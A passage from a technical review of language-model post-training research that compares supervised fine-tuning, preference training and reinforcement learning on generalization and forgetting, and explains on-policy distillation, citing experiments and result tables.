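Sharma and colleagues illustrate one explanation with a simulation of 100 possible responses, ranked from worst to best. A weak student mostly picks responses around the 40th percentile, and a strong teacher picks responses around the 80th. Imitating the teacher moves the student to the 80th percentile. Training on comparisons between pairs of the student's own responses moves it only part of the way, because hardly any of those responses are good enough to show what the best ones look like. This is an example of the narrow exploration discussed in the earlier section on training.

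The way the researchers built their pairs may be another reason that training on them added nothing to imitating GPT-4. When GPT-4 wrote one answer and a much weaker model wrote the other, GPT-4's answer presumably won almost every time. The chosen response in such pairs always comes from outside and the rejected one from the model being trained, and the mathematics of DPO shows that training on them can amount to little more than imitation. The researchers did find that these pairs worked better than pairs of the model's own responses, but they didn't test repeated rounds of fresh samples, which gave large gains in Lanchantin and colleagues' experiments.

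There is also evidence that preference training can help without a stronger model. Geng and colleagues improved Tülu with chosen responses from Qwen 2.5 1.5B, which scored much lower than Tülu on average, and rejected responses from the smaller 0.5B version. The gap that Sharma and colleagues identified can't explain that improvement.

A further test swapped the preference data of two models. Mistral 7B reached a win rate of 71.1% with pairs that included its own responses and 68.5% with pairs made for Llama 7B. Llama reached 45.0% with its own pairs and 47.6% with Mistral's. These differences are small, given standard errors of about 1.7 points, and the choice of base model mattered far more. However, GPT-3.5 presumably wrote one response in every pair, so the swap changed only the other response.

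Sharma and colleagues don't extend their conclusion to human feedback. People hired to write thousands of answers have little reason to make each one thorough, although they may prefer thorough answers when they compare them. Comparing answers also takes people less effort than writing them, whereas for an AI model comparing often costs more than writing. A developer with a strong model can therefore get much of the benefit of AI feedback from better example answers, but one who relies on people may not be able to.

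### Changing the rules after training

Several studies from 2025 compare imitation with reinforcement learning on narrower tasks, where a program checks the answers. They isolate the effect of learning from the model's own text, but they do not directly test learning from preferences.

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) used two such tasks. In a card game, the model must combine the values of four cards to make 24. During training, a jack, queen and king each count as 10, but in the test they count as 11, 12 and 13. In a navigation task, the model follows directions through city streets. It trains with compass directions such as "north" and then has to answer with relative ones such as "left". The prompt includes the rules each time, so a model that had learned the skill could adapt.

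The researchers first trained Llama 3.2 Vision 11B with SFT so that it could do the tasks. They then continued training from that checkpoint with either PPO or more SFT, using equal computation for each. The table shows accuracy under conditions that differed from training.

| Task and change | Before | After more SFT | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards as text, new values | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
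| Cards as images, new values | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation from text, new directions | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation from images, new directions | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |
| Cards as images, new suit colour | 23.6% | 13.7% | 41.2% |
| Navigation from images, new cities | 16.7% | 11.1% | 77.8% |

PPO improved every score, while SFT lowered them all. The fall from 80.8% to 1.3% happened because every example answer used compass directions, so the SFT model learned to use them whatever the prompt said. A dataset with both kinds of direction might have prevented this, but the experiment didn't test SFT with one.

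PPO's gains on the card game also depended on letting the model revise its answer after the program flagged a mistake. Accuracy under the new rules rose by 6.0 points with ten attempts per problem, but by only 0.5 with one. Preference training normally scores a single finished response, so the one-attempt result may be more relevant.

Lambert cites this paper as evidence that RLHF generalizes far better than SFT. But its reward came from an automatic check rather than from preferences, so Kirk and colleagues' study, which had mixed results, is better evidence on that claim. A follow-up on models that read both images and text, *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026), accepts that RL generalizes better but tries to narrow the gap by filtering the SFT data. It also cites earlier results in which small models reasoned better after imitating a stronger model than after reinforcement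 learning. Comparisons of the two methods therefore partly reflect differences in their datasets.

### What training makes a model forget

Training a model on one task can make it worse at others, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. To measure this, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, trained each model on IFEval (instructions whose completion a program can check), MMLU or Countdown (an arithmetic puzzle). They then tested it on the other two tasks, as well as on competition math and two sets of safety prompts. For SFT, the models imitated correct answers by Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. For reinforcement learning, the researchers used GRPO, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

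In the table, the gain is the change in accuracy on the training task, in percentage points. The loss is the average fall in accuracy on the other tasks, so a negative loss is an improvement.

| Model and training task | SFT gain | SFT loss | GRPO gain | GRPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, IFEval | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
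| Qwen 2.5 7B, IFEval | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, MMLU | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

SFT improved IFEval scores more, but it nearly always seriously harmed performance elsewhere. Large training steps caused part of this harm. In a related test, where the models imitated their own correct answers, steps a tenth of the size caused less forgetting, but the models fell short on the training task even with five times as many passes through the data.

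GRPO differs from SFT in three ways that could explain the result: it has a KL penalty, it weights responses by their advantage, and it trains on the policy's own text. Removing the penalty made little difference except for the Llama models on IFEval. Replacing GRPO with REINFORCE reduced the gains, but forgetting stayed low in most cases. That left training on the policy's own text as the main explanation.

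To test this, Chen and colleagues had the model write new answers at the start of each pass through the prompts, used a program to select the correct ones, and trained the model to imitate them. This matched or exceeded ordinary SFT on the training task, with little or no forgetting. Forgetting remained severe when all the answers came from the starting model. Imitation therefore need not cause severe forgetting, as long as the model keeps imitating its own recent correct answers.

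### Why a model's own text protects it

SFT and reinforcement learning both move the policy towards a target, but they minimize the KL divergence in opposite directions. SFT minimizes $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{data}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$, which averages over the responses in the dataset. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty minimizes $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi^*)$, which averages over the policy's own responses, where $\pi^*$ is the optimal policy.

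Researchers usually expect SFT to cause less forgetting than reinforcement learning. The SFT loss is large wherever the model assigns low probability to something in the data, so the model has to spread its probability widely. Reinforcement learning can settle on one good kind of response and ignore the others.

Chen and colleagues use a toy model to show that whether reinforcement learning or SFT forgets more depends on the starting policy. They represent old knowledge and a new task as two separate bell curves. If the policy starts as a single bell curve over the old knowledge, it has to move away to reach the new task, and reinforcement learning forgets slightly more than SFT. If the policy starts with two bell curves, one of them near the new task, reinforcement learning shifts only that one, while SFT stretches the policy to cover the new data and takes probability from the old curve.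 The second case is probably closer to reality because language models can already do many different things, though two bell curves are a very rough picture of a language model.

*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) proposes, more generally, that the further training moves a model's responses on the new task from those of the starting model, measured by KL divergence, the more the model forgets about old tasks. Models trained with reinforcement learning forget less because, among the many policies that solve a task, reinforcement learning tends to find one close to the starting model.

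They tested this with a small network that had to say whether a handwritten digit was odd or even. Any even digit counted as a correct answer for an even image, so many different policies were perfect. The KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, whichever training method they used. When they calculated the set of correct labels closest to the network's existing behaviour and used it for SFT, the network forgot even less than it did with reinforcement learning.

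In language models, the same measure explained 71% of the variation. Lambert quotes the 96% without mentioning that it comes from the digit task. Chen and colleagues report that the rule doesn't always hold in their experiments, so it seems reasonable to treat the KL divergence as a useful warning sign rather than a law.

One of Shenfeld and colleagues' experiments bears directly on preference data. They taught Qwen 2.5 3B Instruct to answer science questions in four ways.

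| Method | Whose responses | Learns from bad responses? | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | The model's own | Yes | Low |
| REINFORCE on correct answers only | The model's own | No | Low |
| SFT | Outside | No | High |
| SimPO on stored pairs | Outside | Yes | High |

Models trained with SimPO, a relative of DPO, on pairs of correct and incorrect answers lost roughly as much of their other abilities as models trained with SFT. Training on a stored dataset of comparisons therefore doesn't by itself protect those abilities. The labels came from known answers rather than from raters, but the training method was the same as for preference datasets.

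Training on fresh samples doesn't always prevent forgetting when the reward comes from a reward model. In Lanchantin and colleagues' experiments and in *R-Align*, reinforcement learning on chat prompts made models worse at competition math. A checker that accepts any correct answer lets the model keep its habits, but a reward model that gives higher scores to longer or friendlier answers pushes it to change them. This may be why models that forget little when trained on checked tasks sometimes forget more in preference training.

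### Whether imitation can be skipped

Chu and colleagues tried to train the base version of Llama 3.2 on the card game without SFT, and every run failed. The model wrote long, rambling responses from which the program couldn't extract an answer, so there was no useful reward to learn from.

DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an experimental forerunner of DeepSeek R1, is the best-known success of reinforcement learning without supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Its developers trained a base model directly with rewards from automatic checks. Chu and colleagues do not think this contradicts their own result, because the two experiments started from different base models. SFT appears to be unnecessary if the base model already produces some answers that the checker can read and accept.

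It's less clear whether this would work with preferences alone. A reward model scores any text, so a badly formatted answer wouldn't stop training in the same way. But developers usually train reward models on responses from models that have already had SFT, so the scores would be unreliable for rambling text from a base model. Developers would first have to collect comparisons of such text, where both responses are often useless.

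Devine trained two models on the Mitsu preference pairs: Suzume, which had already been through multilingual SFT, and Llama 3 8B Instruct, which scored lower. The comparison shows only the value of an additional round of SFT in many languages. It doesn't test skipping SFT altogether, because Meta had already trained Llama 3 8B Instruct to follow instructions, and because ORPO, the method Devine used, also trains the model to imitate the chosen responses.

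A small amount of imitation can be enough, however. In Sharma and colleagues' experiments, about 4,600 example answers were nearly as useful as ten times as many. Too much imitation can hinder reinforcement learning. When Chu and colleagues started PPO from a model that had trained for too long on one set of card values, the model couldn't recover its ability to use the others. A short SFT stage that teaches the format and leaves the model flexible seems to prepare it better for reinforcement learning than a long one.

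### On-policy distillation

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Ordinarily, the student imitates answers written by the teacher, such as GPT-4. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the response and the teacher evaluates every token. The student therefore explores, as in reinforcement learning, but still learns to behave like the teacher, as in imitation.

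For a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ sampled from the student $\pi_\theta$, the loss given by Lambert is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{OPD}} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta} \sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi_T(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)$$

where $\pi_T$ is the teacher. In practice, developers can give each token a score and use it as the advantage in a reinforcement learning update:

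$$A_t = \log \pi_T(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Suppose the student writes that the Eiffel Tower opened in 1887. If the student gave "1887" a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.05, the token's score is about −2.3, and the update makes the token less likely. If the student gave the next word a probability of 0.1 and the teacher gives it 0.4, that word's score is about 1.4. These scores show where the mistake is, whereas a preference label would only rank the whole response below another.

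The method also addresses exposure bias, because the teacher shows the student how to continue from the student's own mistakes. Ordinary distillation covers only the situations that arise in the teacher's text.

The loss above, summed over a response, equals $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_T)$. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty minimizes the same quantity with $\pi^*$ in place of $\pi_T$, so RLHF can be seen as on-policy distillation from an ideal teacher. Nobody can calculate that teacher's probabilities, so RLHF has to estimate the direction of improvement from one score per response. A real teacher's probabilities are available at every token, but the teacher may be far from ideal. If the loss reaches zero, the student has become a copy of the teacher, and any further improvement has to come from an added reward.

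The method is also limited in practice because developers need the teacher's token probabilities, and the two models usually have to divide text into the same tokens. These conditions are easiest to meet within one company. Lambert describes how the developers of DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash each trained separate specialist models and then used them as teachers for a single student.

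A model can also be its own teacher if it gets extra information. For its coding model Composer 2.5, the company Cursor had a model review its own attempts for common bugs and insert a hint wherever it found a bug. Cursor then trained the same model, without the hint, to match the probabilities it gave with the hint.
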